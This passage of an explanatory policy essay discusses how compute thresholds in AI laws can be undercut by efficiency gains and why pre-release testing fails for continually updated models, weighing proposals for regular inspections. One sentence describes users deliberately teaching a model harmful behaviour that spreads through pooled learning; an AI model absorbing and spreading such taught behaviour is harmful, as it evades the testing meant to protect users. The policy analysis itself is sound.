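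### Why compute thresholds could miss it

Some laws apply to AI models based on how much computation went into training them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. With a compute multiplier of 100, a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations using only 5 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

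Ordinary progress already has a similar effect. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scores 147 on Epoch AI's general index. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 86 times fewer. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of computation for its ability, so GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 11 times as many as Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2.5 learned partly from stronger models' outputs, its total leaves out the computation that produced them.

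A method that saved data but not computation could also escape notice. A developer might teach a finished model a new profession with a tiny fraction of the original training, so the total computation would hardly change. The threshold would still cover the largest models, but it would no longer track what they could do. The EU's Act partly allows for this by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold as algorithms improve, though the Commission would have to learn of the improvement first.

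### Tests before release and the case for inspections

Patel points out that tests done before release become unreliable once a developer updates the model every day from millions of sessions, because the model keeps changing after the test. A model might be unable to plan a cyberattack at release and learn to do so a week later. Users could also deliberately teach it harmful behaviour, which would spread to other users' copies if the developer pooled what each copy learned. Patel knows of little research on preventing this.

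Patel therefore proposes that if governments want to test for such risks, they should inspect developers monthly or quarterly rather than only between training and release. If inspections covered internal models, they could also reach those models earlier. A quarterly inspection would have reached Mythos at least a month before its public release, while a test just before release would have come after nearly four months of use inside the company.

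But even frequent inspections would cover only a small sample of a model's versions. At Cursor's pace, a model would go through 144 versions between monthly visits. Inspectors would need a continuous record between visits, such as automatic tests on every version. They would also have to test how fast a model learns, as well as what it can already do. One way would be to give it a few examples of a dangerous skill, in isolation, and measure how much it improves.

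Patel also argues that governments shouldn't lock in a safety regime yet, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year and early laws could entrench a way of testing that stops making sense. This is a strong objection to writing a compute figure or a single test into law with no means of changing it.

It is a much weaker reason to delay everything. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from below 1% to 62.7% in about five months, and laws usually take longer than that to pass. Patel's own inspections would need trained inspectors, legal access to private models and a duty on companies to report what they use internally. A government could not set up any of these in the weeks after a breakthrough. Those powers depend little on how a model learns, so a government could create them now and let inspectors choose the tests and update them as models change.
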